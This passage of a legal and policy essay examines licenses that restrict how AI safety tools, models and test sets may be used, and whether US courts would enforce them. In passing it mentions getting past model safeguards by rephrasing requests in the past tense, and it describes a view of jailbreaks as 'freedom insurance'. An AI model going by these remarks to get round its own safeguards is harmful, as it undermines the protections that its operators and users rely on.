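2. The start-up may sell the package, but it has to include a complete copy of the license. It must also write the forbidden uses into its sales contract as an enforceable provision, notify the insurer of them and require the insurer to comply.
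3. The insurer must keep to the list. If it hands the software to a subsidiary or an outside claims handler, it takes on the start-up's duties toward them.

If everyone does this, the insurer breaks its contract with the start-up as soon as it uses the score to refuse a claim. It also violates the university's license, a copy of which came with the software.

Suppose the start-up uses its ordinary sales contract and leaves out the use restriction. The insurer hasn't agreed to any ban and may never have heard of the university. If it passes the software to a second insurer, that copy and every later one will also lack the restriction. The university would have to discover the omission, trace the copies and persuade each holder to accept new terms. Meanwhile, the forbidden use continues inside an insurance office, where the university can't see it.

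The start-up has clearly broken its obligations. But the termination section applies when one of the "restricted uses" occurs, and leaving out a license isn't obviously a use. The university might instead argue that permission to distribute the library depended on passing on the terms, much as Jacobsen argued about his model railroad software. It is harder to say whether the university could also sue the insurer.

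The chain can weaken in less obvious ways. The start-up might keep the library on its own server and sell access to it. Because it wouldn't hand over a copy, it probably wouldn't have to include the license. It would still have to put the restrictions in its customer contract, since the flow-down clause covers agreements about use as well as distribution. One of its programmers might also paste a single function into another project, so the RAIL Initiative recommends referring to the license in every file and preferably at every function. Few research libraries carry that many notices, and anyone who copies a function can delete the notice above it.

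### Objections to the drafting

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (Mitchell, 2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell found the general BigScience license vague about its central mechanism. He asked whether the distributor, the original developer or people harmed by misuse must be able to enforce the "enforceable provision". Distributors must also "require" their users to comply, but he could not tell whether that means putting the terms in a contract, warning violators or taking them to court.

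Mitchell sketched a stronger license that would require users to expressly agree to the restrictions, oblige distributors to enforce them and report suspected violations, and let victims enforce them too. These changes would help with the insurer but also make the library riskier to adopt. A three-person start-up might well choose an MIT-licensed alternative to avoid having to police its customers.

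The RAIL Initiative takes a more relaxed approach to enforcement. It advises an owner to contact the violator first, in case of an honest mistake, and then to ask the hosting platform to remove the model. It treats going to court as the exception. This advice is sensible for owners, but it doesn't cover how much policing a distributor must do under the license.

The forbidden uses raise a more serious problem for safety research, because researchers often have to produce the behavior they want to prevent. One person asked on BLOOM's Hugging Face page about generating sample disinformation for research. The BigScience license probably allows this, because it bans false information only when the purpose is to harm others. The ban on harassing or disparaging people has no such condition, so a literal reading would forbid a tester from making a model write insults about a real politician.

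The source code license is worse for interpretability. Its surveillance clause forbids using the software to detect or infer a person's gender, race, religion or location, among other things. Suppose a team suspects that a chatbot infers its users' gender from their writing and gives women different career advice. The obvious test is to train a probe for gender and run it on real conversations. The clause appears to forbid this, even though the test is meant to expose discrimination. The only exception allows inferring age and medical conditions to improve accessibility.

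Researchers can ask the owner for a separate license, as IBM did with Crockford. The RAIL Initiative also offers research-only licenses for code and models published with academic papers. Its *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses* says some restrictions can be safely relaxed when the work is limited to research. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence began offering AI Pubs licenses to its authors in April 2023 (AAAI, *RAIL License*, 2023). Either route helps if one group owns the whole tool. A tool built from three restricted libraries may need three permissions, and a research-only license would keep an AI company from running the tool on its live product.

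Behavioral-use licenses can be hard to combine with other licenses. Contractor and colleagues conceded that nobody can add use restrictions to code received under version 3 of the GPL, though they can be added to Apache 2.0 code. The documentation for ccBT, a BitTorrent project, places the software under version 2 of the GPL, which lets people distribute modified copies, but also applies a RAIL that does not permit distribution or derivatives. These terms contradict each other. Two behavioral-use licenses are easier to combine, but the user must then obey both sets of restrictions. Contractor and colleagues hoped that standard clauses would limit the confusion, and the initiative has since built a license generator with a fixed set of clauses.

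Responsibility for other people's conduct is the hardest of these problems to fix with better wording. If a researcher uses BLOOM to write a thousand attack prompts and publishes them as a test set, paragraph 6 makes the researcher accountable for the "subsequent uses" of those prompts, however remote the use and however little the researcher knew about it. The sample license from Contractor and colleagues covers only the licensee and third parties "subject to Your control". That is fairer to the researcher, but it doesn't cover a stranger who downloads the prompts to attack a chatbot.

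### Deterrence without lawsuits

Supporters answer the objection that owners will rarely sue by arguing that a restriction can work without a lawsuit. Contractor and colleagues point out that companies have their lawyers review software licenses, and predict that these companies will obey the restrictions to avoid expensive litigation. An OECD catalogue entry, *BigScience OpenRAIL-M License*, likewise suggests that the clauses may dissuade people before anyone considers enforcement. It concedes that the clauses alone may not prevent misuse, and presents the flow-down clause as a way to extend the deterrent to users of derivatives.

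Mitchell agrees that a credible threat of legal action can deter people surprisingly well, at least those who read the terms and could be taken to court or hurt by public criticism. An insurance company fits this description much better than an anonymous person removing the safeguards from a model at home.

The JSON License offers some evidence that institutions take license terms seriously, as supporters claim. Red Hat's lawyers noticed its nine-word restriction against using the software for "evil", even though it was buried in a large package. But the organizations responded by avoiding the code or asking for an exception, although they had no plans to misuse it. If a safety tool's license had the same effect, it would drive away the companies most likely to use the tool well. A precise list of forbidden uses should deter fewer of them than the word "evil", which is a good argument for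 standard wording.

### What IEEE 2840 settles

The engineering association IEEE began work on a standard for these licenses in September 2019, under a working group chaired by Danish Contractor. IEEE's board approved the standard, IEEE 2840, in November 2024, and the 19-page document came out in May 2025.

According to IEEE (2025), the standard sets out which clauses a compliant license must include, lets owners add others, and specifies how to define a derivative work. The clauses must address how people use the technology in terms of its capabilities, its consequences, and the areas where they apply it. The standard recommends, but does not require, putting "RAIL" in the license's name, with letters that indicate the restricted parts.

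The IEEE 2840 standard gives drafters a common structure and could prevent some of the mistakes in the early licenses. It covers applications, models and source code but not data, so it has no standard terms for an owner who wants to restrict a test set of dangerous prompts. It also leaves the definition of a license or contract to existing law, so a license can comply fully with the standard and still fail in court.

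## Arguments for and against restricting safety tools by license

The case for restricting a safety tool depends on who would misuse it, and on how much useful work the same restrictions would discourage.

### Safeguards that also censor

Attack-testing tools can obviously be misused, and Ball and Hackemann argue in *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that ordinary safeguards can be too. The methods that make a model refuse to explain bomb-making can also make it refuse to discuss a massacre or criticize a president. Ball and Hackemann count such refusals as misuse if they violate internationally recognized human rights, or if they serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or contest the decision.

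Their comparison of the main methods shows what a censor would need for each:

| Method | Access | Computing power | Expertise | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data before training | The training pipeline | Very high | High | Fundamental |
| Further training toward preferred answers | The model's weights | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Persistent |
| Hidden instructions and filters while the model runs | The running system | Negligible to moderate | Low to moderate | Superficial |

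Political censorship in China already uses some methods similar to those of AI safety tools. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, much like a safety test set, except that about half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Financial Times journalists also watched the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it.

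Filters are cheap to run, and developers publish safety classifiers for others to reuse, so an owner could release one under a license that bans using it for censorship. But Ball and Hackemann worry most about misuse by governments and the companies that train large models. A government can ignore a license, and a large AI company can train its own classifier. Giving a model hidden instructions doesn't require licensed software.

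Ball and Hackemann oppose halting alignment research. They want companies to disclose their alignment methods, at least to independent auditors. They also want competition among models, better public education, and tests of political bias and suppressed information that work without the model provider's cooperation. They don't propose licensing, but such tests would be easier to run if the provider couldn't use a license to object.

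They also describe a libertarian view, which they don't share, that jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) are "freedom insurance", like the private networks people use to evade internet censorship. On this view, a tool's owner who forbids using it to get past a model's safeguards also forbids citizens from using it to get past safeguards that a censor has imposed.

### A license that spreads safety rules

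A RAIL restricts what people do with a tool. *A Viral License for AI Safety*, by Vendrov and Kozak, proposes a license that would also govern how people develop AI. AI research builds heavily on shared code and trained models, most of which are under permissive licenses. Vendrov and Kozak reason that if this shared work carried a copyleft-style safety license, the first artificial general intelligence would be more likely to come from developers who followed the license's rules.

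They suggest several clauses:

- Anyone who builds on the code or models must publish the results under the same license or a more restrictive one.
- Developers commit to transparency or an external audit. Vendrov and Kozak concede that this is hard without an organization to do the auditing, and that full public transparency could help attackers.
- Before releasing a model, developers show it to an outside safety researcher, or describe it to the community a week ahead without giving the exact code or weights.
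- Developers follow a fixed list of best practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses.

Many safety measures don't exist yet, so the license would need a way to add them. The GPL has an optional clause that lets users choose any later version of the license. Vendrov and Kozak consider a stricter rule under which the latest version would apply to all code released under earlier ones. A committee of respected people from AI safety and policy would decide whether someone had broken the license, perhaps with an automated test to help. After a drastic violation, everyone in the scheme might have to stop publishing work that builds on the licensed code.

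A commenter on the proposal objected that large companies take great care to avoid GPL software and write their own closed versions instead. Google could do the same with AI tools, the commenter argued, because it has more data and engineers than almost anyone. The authors replied that the GPL is close to the worst case for such companies because it stops them from keeping their software proprietary, whereas most of the safety clauses would add only a small overhead. They said the versioning rule was an exception because it might give a third party too much control over a company's future. The commenter largely accepted this.

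The reply is convincing for a week's notice but less so for an audit, which could be expensive and expose trade secrets. Rebuilding is also getting easier. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Apple computers, moved its code to the GPL after it found people using language models to escape license terms. A company that dislikes the terms of an evaluation harness could probably replace it quickly, but a large collection of sparse autoencoders would be harder to replace because they are expensive to train.

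### Harm avoided and research lost

Vendrov and Kozak left open whether licenses "deter friendly actors without affecting malicious actors". Stallman is sure that use restrictions fail, and compares them to pushing an object with a long piece of cooked spaghetti. But a license can be worthwhile without stopping every misuser, as long as it prevents more harm than the value of the safety work it discourages.

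Let *H* be the total harm that misusers would do with a tool and *d* the share of that harm the license prevents. Let *V* be the total value of researchers' work with the tool and *r* the share lost because of the license. The restriction is worthwhile if *dH* is greater than *rV*.

A comparison of the harm a license prevents with the research it hinders should leave out people who simply switch tools. A criminal who gives up one attack library and downloads another still does the harm. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where the attacker would have got the knowledge anyway. A researcher who moves to an equally good MIT-licensed library loses very little.

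In a hypothetical example, an attack-testing tool has 950 potential users who would each do safety research worth one unit, and 50 who would each do 100 units of harm. The license deters a tenth of the researchers, which loses 95 units of research value.

| Misusers deterred | Harm avoided | Research lost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0 | 95 | −95 |
| 1 of 50 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 5 of 50 | 500 | 95 | 405 |

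The license needs to prevent only 1.9% of the harm to break even, and this seemingly low threshold is the best argument for restricting dangerous tools. But the result depends on *d*. If the license deters no misusers, it does no good, however dangerous the tool is. Counting the people deterred can also be misleading, because if one ransomware gang does nearly all the harm, deterring ten pranksters won't prevent 1.9% of it.

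*d* probably varies a lot between tools, since the threat of a lawsuit works best on institutions. Mitchell notes that even when the owner can find a violator, a lawsuit can win at most what the violator can give, which may be little more than a promise to stop.

Cobalt Strike offers some evidence that criminals get around license restrictions. Security teams buy this program to imitate an intruder who has already broken into a network. Its owner, Fortra, vets buyers and requires them to follow usage restrictions, which gives it far more control than any license on a public repository would. Criminals still stole and altered older copies. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links the ransomware associated with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries.

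In March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a health-sector security group to disrupt servers behind attacks that used cracked versions of Cobalt Strike. Two years later, Fortra reported that the effort had cut cracked versions by 80% (*Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%*, 2025). Fortra also describes a 2024 police operation that flagged 690 internet addresses, 593 of which service providers took down.

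The vetting may have kept some criminals out, but nobody can count them. Unauthorized use fell after the partners began seizing domains and taking down servers, not when Fortra wrote its restrictions. The 80% figure is Fortra's count of copies, which doesn't show whether criminals switched to other tools, as some may have. Investigators could find Cobalt Strike because its users controlled their victims' computers through servers on the internet. Someone who runs an attack library on a home computer against a downloaded model uses no such server for investigators to find.

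A badly written restriction can also do harm by keeping good users away. Christopher Moran, a programmer, gives an example in The Gradient's *Machine Learning, Ethics, and Open Source Licensing (Part II/II)*. The Do No Harm License excludes organizations that lobby for, or earn most of their income from, nuclear energy or warfare. If a neural-network library used this license, operators of nuclear reactors couldn't use the library to detect malware, although the public badly needs them to. Moran prefers a short list of specific prohibitions, as in a RAIL, because users can check whether they comply.

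Mitchell, in *Ethical Licenses Talking Points*, answers the worry that restrictions reduce adoption with "That's the point," because an ethical license fails if unethical users adopt the software. He accepts that some large organizations will stay away even if their use would be fine, because they approve each license once for every possible use. The PolyForm Noncommercial license addresses this with a safe harbor that lets a charity approve the license for the whole organization without examining each project. A safety tool's owner could write a similar safe harbor for universities and government AI institutes, which should reduce *r*.

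Mitchell also argues that some developers won't publish at all unless they can attach ethical terms. If a tool would otherwise stay private, a restricted release adds to safety research rather than reducing it, and even a license that deters nobody could be better than no release. But in that case, harm from misusers the license doesn't deter counts against releasing the tool.

### The argument from principle

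Stallman would object to use restrictions even if they worked. He compares a general-purpose program to a pen, which people can use to write terrible things, including an order to torture someone. He thinks pen manufacturers should not have the power to control what people write, and that software developers should not have that power over their users either.

His practical argument is harder to answer. A license that bans fraud adds little because fraud is already a crime. A license that bans torture fails because a state that tortures will ignore it or have its own courts dismiss the case. A license therefore adds the most against harmful conduct that is legal and carried out by private parties. An insurer that scores its customers' honesty might be an example.

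Matthew Garrett, a developer in the free software movement who writes as mjg59 (2019), points out that copyleft protects a neighbor's freedom to share code but doesn't stop anyone from using the code to take away other freedoms. He thinks programmers may legitimately be appalled that their work helps governments carry out mass surveillance, detention and even genocide. Such programmers may find it worth refusing permission even if doing so prevents no harm. Weighing the harm a license prevents against the research it hinders leaves out this motive.

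### A separate ethical commons

Mitchell proposes instead that developers who share an ethical view build their own pool of software, alongside open source and under their own rules. Mitchell's *Ethical Subcommons Starter Kit* advises the group to start by writing a code of conduct for users, then test the draft on a collection of example uses, much as programmers test software, and decide in advance how to handle unclear cases. The code can permit them, forbid them or refer them to an established body. Mitchell warns that such a body is hard to set up, and the same warning applies to Vendrov and Kozak's committee.

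The license then requires users to follow the named code of conduct. Mitchell advises against translating the ethics into legal language, because that introduces errors and leaves the group dependent on lawyers to interpret its own rules. If the group revises the code of conduct, it gives the new version a new name, so people can tell which version a project uses.

The group can also enforce its code without the license. It can ignore a violator's requests for help, remove them from the project's repositories and forums, or shut them out of jobs and grants. But somebody has to watch for violations, judge them, act on them and follow through. Mitchell writes that the code becomes a "dead letter" if any of these steps visibly fails.

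AI safety research might suit this approach better than most fields because it is fairly small, and many of its members depend on the same funders and want access to each other's work. Losing that funding or access would hurt a researcher or a start-up, but would not affect an outsider who only wants the code. The wider movement for "ethical source" software, which restricts unethical uses, has seen relatively limited adoption, according to The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’*.

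### What deepfake developers thought they could control

*Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with eleven people involved in a project that relied on this kind of social pressure. The project developed an open source program for making deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. It publicly opposed using the program for non-consensual pornography, which made up 96% of online deepfakes in a 2019 count.

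The leaders had put the software under the GPL and believed this left them unable to control its use. "There is no takesies-backsies," one contributor said. That was practically true by then, since changing the license would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors. But one leader who complained about the lack of control had helped choose the GPL and didn't describe using it as a choice.

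They had also considered building in a filter against pornography. Many thought this pointless because anyone could remove it from the source code. One leader feared that a filter would drive users to a copy without it, and to a new community without the project's rules. Another participant disagreed, saying that many people who want such videos have no interest in how the software works and would be stopped by a filter they couldn't remove.

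So the project mainly refused to help such users, and moderators banned people who asked for advice on making pornographic deepfakes. This had limits because, as one leader said, people who use the software that way "are not going to tell us". Another leader sometimes saw evidence of pornographic use in crash reports but ignored it because the reports helped him improve the program.

Pressure from large platforms had a clearer effect. Google removed the project from its search results, and GitHub put it behind a login page. One leader said the project wrote its public ethics statements in response, and it adopted a code of conduct for contributors so that GitHub would lift the login requirement.

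The interviews show how a license can shape what developers think they are responsible for. They can't show that a behavioral-use license would have failed, because the project never tried one. They are also limited to eleven volunteers in one community, describing their own conduct. Widder and colleagues also found that open code made it easier to hold people accountable for flaws in the software than for harmful uses of it. Anyone can inspect a published program for hidden malware, but the code doesn't reveal who is using it or why.

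### What a delay could do for defenders

A delay has a more modest purpose than a permanent ban. It could give defenders time to fix a weakness before attackers learn about it. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this works for ordinary software because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

OpenAI borrowed the practice of delaying disclosure of software flaws in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages over several months. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them pointed out that such delays in software often last only about a month.

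Shevlane and Dafoe warn that some weaknesses have no cheap fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only simple and complete remedy was to stop using master keys. In such cases, a short delay before publication doesn't help defenders much.

Advance warning of an attack helps protect some AI models more than others. If a safety team finds prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards, the company hosting it can update its filter for every user at once, so a few weeks' warning could be very useful. But nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and an attacker can keep using the vulnerable copy.

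A delay also works better if researchers hold back the right material. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it themselves. A ready-made attack tool brings less skilled people into this group. A team could therefore describe a weakness publicly but keep the working prompts and the easy-to-use program private.

A delayed-open license lets attackers read the code from the first day, and the Business Source License (BUSL) can even put defenders at a disadvantage. Unless the owner grants an exception, an AI company has to pay or wait up to four years to use a new classifier to protect its live products, while an attacker can practice getting past the published copy.

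A University of Washington team instead controlled access to the tool. It had designed its model, Grover, to generate fake news so that others could learn to detect it. For several months, researchers had to email the team to get the larger versions, which it then released to everyone. The right length for such a delay depends on how quickly defenders can act and how soon attackers would find the same weakness on their own.

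## Whether the restrictions can be enforced

Grover's developers could refuse a request for access by not replying. An owner who has already published a tool has to sue to enforce the license, or at least be able to threaten to. The owner can sue a violator for copyright infringement, which requires a copyright in what the violator copied, or for breach of contract, which requires an agreement between them.

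Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, examine both kinds of claim for AI models under US law and doubt that an owner would have much success with either. They knew of no model creator that had asked a court for damages or an injunction over such terms, though there had been many chances to do so. Stable Diffusion's license, for example, forbids harassment, yet people have often used the model to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Because large AI companies can afford lawyers, Henderson and Lemley suspect that weak legal claims explain the lack of lawsuits better than cost does.

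The article is about models, but safety research software also includes a lot of ordinary code, which copyright protects much better. The same license can therefore be enforceable for a project's code and nearly unenforceable for its models.

### Weights and generated text

US copyright requires a human author. The people who train a model choose its data and training method, but nobody chooses the value of any particular weight. Henderson and Lemley compare this with the Copyright Office's view of prompts. The Office likens a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, and it doesn't treat the person who wrote the prompt as the author of the result because the machine determines how the instructions are carried out. The control that people have over weights through training is at least as indirect. Copyright also excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation, and a model's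 weights are essentially a very long procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

An owner could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though people can't read that either. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces object code from a program that somebody wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. Their reasoning applies equally to a sparse autoencoder. A researcher chooses the size of its dictionary and the penalty for using many features, but the training process sets its weights.

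The owner might claim the weights as a compilation of the training data instead. US law protects a creative selection of data but not the labor of collecting it, and taking everything available on the internet isn't a creative selection. An AI company would also be reluctant to argue in court that its model contains its training data, because authors who are suing AI companies say the same thing.

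If this prediction about what courts will do is right, behavioral-use licenses are weakest for the trained parts of a safety tool, such as classifiers, probes and sparse autoencoders.

Test sets fall in between, because copyright covers questions that a researcher wrote but probably not attack prompts that a model generated. In its 2023 decision on the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Copyright Office registered the book as a compilation but refused to protect its individual AI-made images. By the same reasoning, a researcher who picks 1,000 prompts out of 50,000 that a model generated might hold copyright in the selection but not in the individual prompts. Someone who copied only the twenty most dangerous prompts would probably not be infringing copyright.

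### Whether the user agreed to anything

Without a copyright, the owner needs a contract to enforce the restrictions. US courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking a box and refuse to enforce terms that a company merely posts on its site. Their rulings are less predictable when a notice beside a sign-in button says that whoever continues accepts the terms. The official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion require a click, but many other copies don't because people re-upload the models with the license altered or missing.

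A researcher can install an interpretability library with one command and never see the license file in its public repository, so the license is more like a posted notice than terms the researcher clicked to accept. If copyright protects the code, not having seen the license hardly helps the researcher, because copying requires permission and only the license gives it. But copying weights that nobody owns requires no permission, so without an agreement there may be nothing to enforce. Anyone who wants to restrict the use of a sparse autoencoder should therefore at least make people click to accept the terms before they download it.

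### When copyright law overrides the contract

In the United States, copyright is federal law, while contract law is state law. The Copyright Act bars states from enforcing rights equivalent to copyright, a rule called preemption. It is meant to stop people from using state law to restrict what Congress left free for everyone, such as facts and ideas. The rule can therefore defeat a contract claim over material that copyright doesn't protect, and Henderson and Lemley expect model weights and outputs to be such material.

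Courts usually ask whether the contract claim contains an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, but they disagree about what counts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a case about a license that banned commercial use of a database, the Seventh Circuit found the extra element in the agreement itself. Nearly every contract passes that test, and many courts have adopted it. In 2022, the Second Circuit was much stricter with Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics that Genius doesn't own. Genius claimed that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms of use. The court rejected the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law already governs.

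A California federal judge, William Alsup, used a broader test in 2024 in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*. Bright Data had collected public posts from the social network X and sold them. Alsup asked whether enforcing X's terms would frustrate the purposes of the Copyright Act, and decided that it would. The posts belonged to X's users, not to X. The terms would have prevented people from relying on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission, and would have restricted the use of material that copyright does not protect, such as user names. He added that state privacy laws should survive because they protect different interests.

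Henderson and Lemley expect different results for different kinds of AI terms:

| Term | Courts that follow *ProCD* | Second Circuit | Judge Alsup's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training of competing models on the outputs | May survive | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| No commercial use of the weights | Almost certainly survives | Fails if the "use" is copying unprotected material | At risk, even if the owner only wants payment |
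| No disinformation, malware or impersonation | Probably survives | Has a chance if the harmful purpose counts as an extra element | Should survive on policy grounds, but could fail |

Bans on competition are the least likely to be enforceable because they come closest to creating a private copyright. They may also break antitrust law. Henderson and Lemley see some hypocrisy in them, since the companies that impose them defend their own training on other people's work as fair use.

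Responsible-use terms have a better chance of being enforced. Henderson and Lemley imagine that a group runs a disinformation campaign through ChatGPT and OpenAI sues its leaders for breach of contract. The claim is weaker because the group copied text that OpenAI doesn't own. But OpenAI could answer that it objects to the campaign's purpose and the damage to its own reputation, not to the copying. Henderson and Lemley think the terms most likely to survive are highly specific, have little to do with copying, and were actually agreed to by the user. By that standard, a clause against making malware is more likely to survive than one against "harmful" use.

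The line between the two groups matters for delayed-open licenses too. BUSL's limit on production use resembles a ban on commercial use, and the owner offers a paid license to anyone who wants to exceed it. The Functional Source License bans competing uses, so it more closely resembles the terms that Henderson and Lemley expect to fail. But it usually covers code, and the code's owner could sue for infringement. The defendant might then plead copyright misuse, a defense against owners who use a copyright to gain control beyond what it grants. In the leading case, *Lasercomb v. Reynolds*, the license barred the customer from developing competing products for 99 years. The Functional Source License's ban lasts two years and leaves competitors free to write their own program, so this defense would be much harder to win.

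Large AI companies have another reason not to sue. They train on data from websites whose terms often forbid it, and a ruling that upheld one company's terms of use would help those websites sue any company in the industry. Such a precedent would be less of a threat to a university that publishes an evaluation library, but the university also has less money for a lawsuit.

### Later recipients and the hacking laws

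Unlike copyright, which binds everyone, a contract binds only the parties to it. Suppose a student accepts the terms for a safety classifier and then posts its weights on another site without the terms. The owner could sue the student, who may not be able to pay much. A company that downloads the second copy has not agreed to the terms, even if they included a flow-down clause. Courts have sometimes enforced restrictions against later holders of a physical object or a piece of software, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that they would do this for weights or outputs, which may not be anyone's property.

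The federal Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, seems unlikely to help enforce the restrictions. Openly published weights have no lock. A model's training to refuse harmful requests is a weak lock at best, since users can sometimes defeat it by rephrasing a request in the past tense. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the view that getting around such safeguards is not circumvention under the DMCA, and that AI researchers therefore needed no exemption.

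The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes hacking. Some courts once applied it to people who used a website in ways its terms prohibited, but in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that someone with lawful access doesn't violate the act merely by misusing that access. Henderson and Lemley conclude that removing a filter from a model on one's own computer isn't hacking, though using the model to break into somebody else's system still is.

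These readings of the DMCA and the CFAA deprive owners of a way to enforce their restrictions, but they also protect researchers who attack models to find weaknesses. The contract terms can still intimidate those researchers. Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have threatened people over unwelcome results by accusing them of breaching the terms of service.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can enforce its terms without going to court. When a political committee used OpenAI's model to build a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, OpenAI closed the developer's account. A company that has published its model's weights can't cut off users this way. California's AI Transparency Act nevertheless relies on licenses. It requires companies to make their licensees keep a hidden label in generated content, and to revoke the license within 96 hours of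 learning that a licensee has disabled the label. Henderson and Lemley warn that revoking an unenforceable license won't accomplish much. They would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly. San Francisco's city attorney, for example, did not need to wait for a license to be enforced before suing website operators over sexual deepfakes made with open models.

### Promises and conditions in code licenses

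Copyright protects code that people write. In Henderson and Lemley's example, a developer licenses code for noncommercial use only. If a competitor ignores that limit, the developer can sue over any act that would infringe the copyright without a license, such as copying or modifying the code.

Breaking a license term normally supports an infringement claim only if the term is a condition on the permission to copy and modify the software. Jacobsen had such a claim over his model railroad software because its terms were conditions. Breaking a covenant, which is a promise the user makes in return for permission, is normally only a breach of contract.

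What the owner can recover depends on whether the violation is copyright infringement or breach of contract. For infringement, the Copyright Act allows an injunction and money damages. The owner can claim either its losses plus the infringer's profits or a sum set by the court, which can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful. An American owner generally must have registered the work before the infringement began to claim the court-set sum or legal fees. Contract damages usually cover only the owner's loss, which may be close to nothing if the tool was free, although a court can sometimes order the other side to do what it promised.

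A copyright owner can't make every license restriction enforceable through copyright by calling it a condition. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a company sold a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft for its users. Blizzard's terms banned bots. The Ninth Circuit held that players who used the bot broke their contract with Blizzard but didn't infringe its copyright, because the bot didn't copy or alter the game. For a broken license term to count as infringement, the court required a connection between the term and one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. The court reasoned that otherwise a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by making the license conditional on users avoiding that conduct.

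That reasoning is a serious obstacle for behavioral-use licenses. The insurer that ran a university's interpretability library on claim letters copied nothing when it refused the claims with the highest fraud scores. The university could argue that running the library copies it into the computer's memory, and that the license didn't permit this copy for fraud scoring. But Blizzard's players also copied the game into memory whenever they played, and that didn't make the ban on bots a matter of copyright.

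The university would probably have a stronger infringement claim against the start-up, which sold the library to the insurer without passing on the license, than against the insurer, which used the library to turn down policyholders. The start-up distributed copies, and distribution is one of the owner's exclusive rights.

Termination clauses can still give the owner a copyright claim. A company that breaks BUSL's terms loses its rights automatically, so each later installation on a new server is a copy made without permission. The RAIL source code license lets the owner terminate it after a forbidden use, which has a similar effect. An owner would do best to send a termination notice first and sue over copies made afterward. This approach would be much harder to use against someone who misuses a tool once and makes no further copies.

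### Code that AI writes or rewrites

Programmers now get much of their code from language models, and US law may give them little ownership of it. The Copyright Office said in March 2023 guidance that it would not register material a machine produced without creative input from a human author. A person can claim the parts they wrote and a creative arrangement of the whole, but must disclose the AI-generated parts when registering the work. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the human-author requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the sole author of a picture, so the courts didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute.

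Suppose a researcher asks a coding agent for an evaluation harness that runs 200 tasks and logs the scores, then publishes what the agent writes. The researcher chose what the program does, which copyright doesn't protect, and the agent decided how to write the code. By the Copyright Office's reasoning, there may be nothing to license, whether under BUSL, a RAIL, the GPL or MIT. If the researcher designed the structure and rewrote the main functions, copyright probably protects those parts. The owner would have to show in court which parts they were, so it makes sense to record who or what wrote each change.

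If copyright doesn't protect AI-written code, its owner might not be able to enforce the license as a contract either. Computer programs are the kind of work copyright covers, so copyright law may preempt a contract claim even when the program itself is unprotected. Henderson and Lemley expect this but note that no court had directly decided it for works made by machines. In practice, an outsider can rarely tell which functions a person wrote, and a cautious company would probably follow the license anyway.

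Language models also make it easier to avoid a license by replacing the code. Writing a new program that does the same job was always lawful, but it could take a team months, so many companies preferred to pay or accept the terms. A coding agent can often do much of that work much faster. Moving to the GPL, as Asahi Linux did, can't prevent an independent rewrite either.

The legal risk depends on the rewriter's method. If they give a model the restricted source code and ask for the same program in different words, the result may be an adaptation, which the Copyright Act reserves to the owner. It is safer to give the model only a description of what the tool does and a set of tests to pass. Programmers have long used a similar "clean room" method, in which the people who write the replacement never see the original, but the original may have been in a language model's training data. Models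 reproduce training data only rarely, but a long passage that matched the original would be evidence of copying. The rewriter also might not own much of the new program, in which case they couldn't stop others from copying it.

Copyright therefore gives safety tools the strongest protection for their code, which is becoming easy to replace, and probably the weakest for their trained weights, which are expensive to produce.

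### Who can sue

By default, the owner of a copyright sues for infringement, and the parties to a contract sue for its breach. This can leave the person harmed unable to sue. For example, a company might improve a BigScience model, and a stranger might use the improved version to harass someone online. Mitchell could not tell from BigScience's OpenRAIL license whether the victim could sue the stranger, or whether BigScience could sue the company for failing to act.

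The victim would have to be a third-party beneficiary, an outsider whom the parties intended their contract to benefit. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free software, is testing this idea in a lawsuit over the GPL. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the Conservancy bought a Vizio television containing GPL software in 2018, asked for the source code, and considered Vizio's responses inadequate. It sued in California in October 2021 as a customer, not as an author of the software, and is asking only for the source code, not for money.

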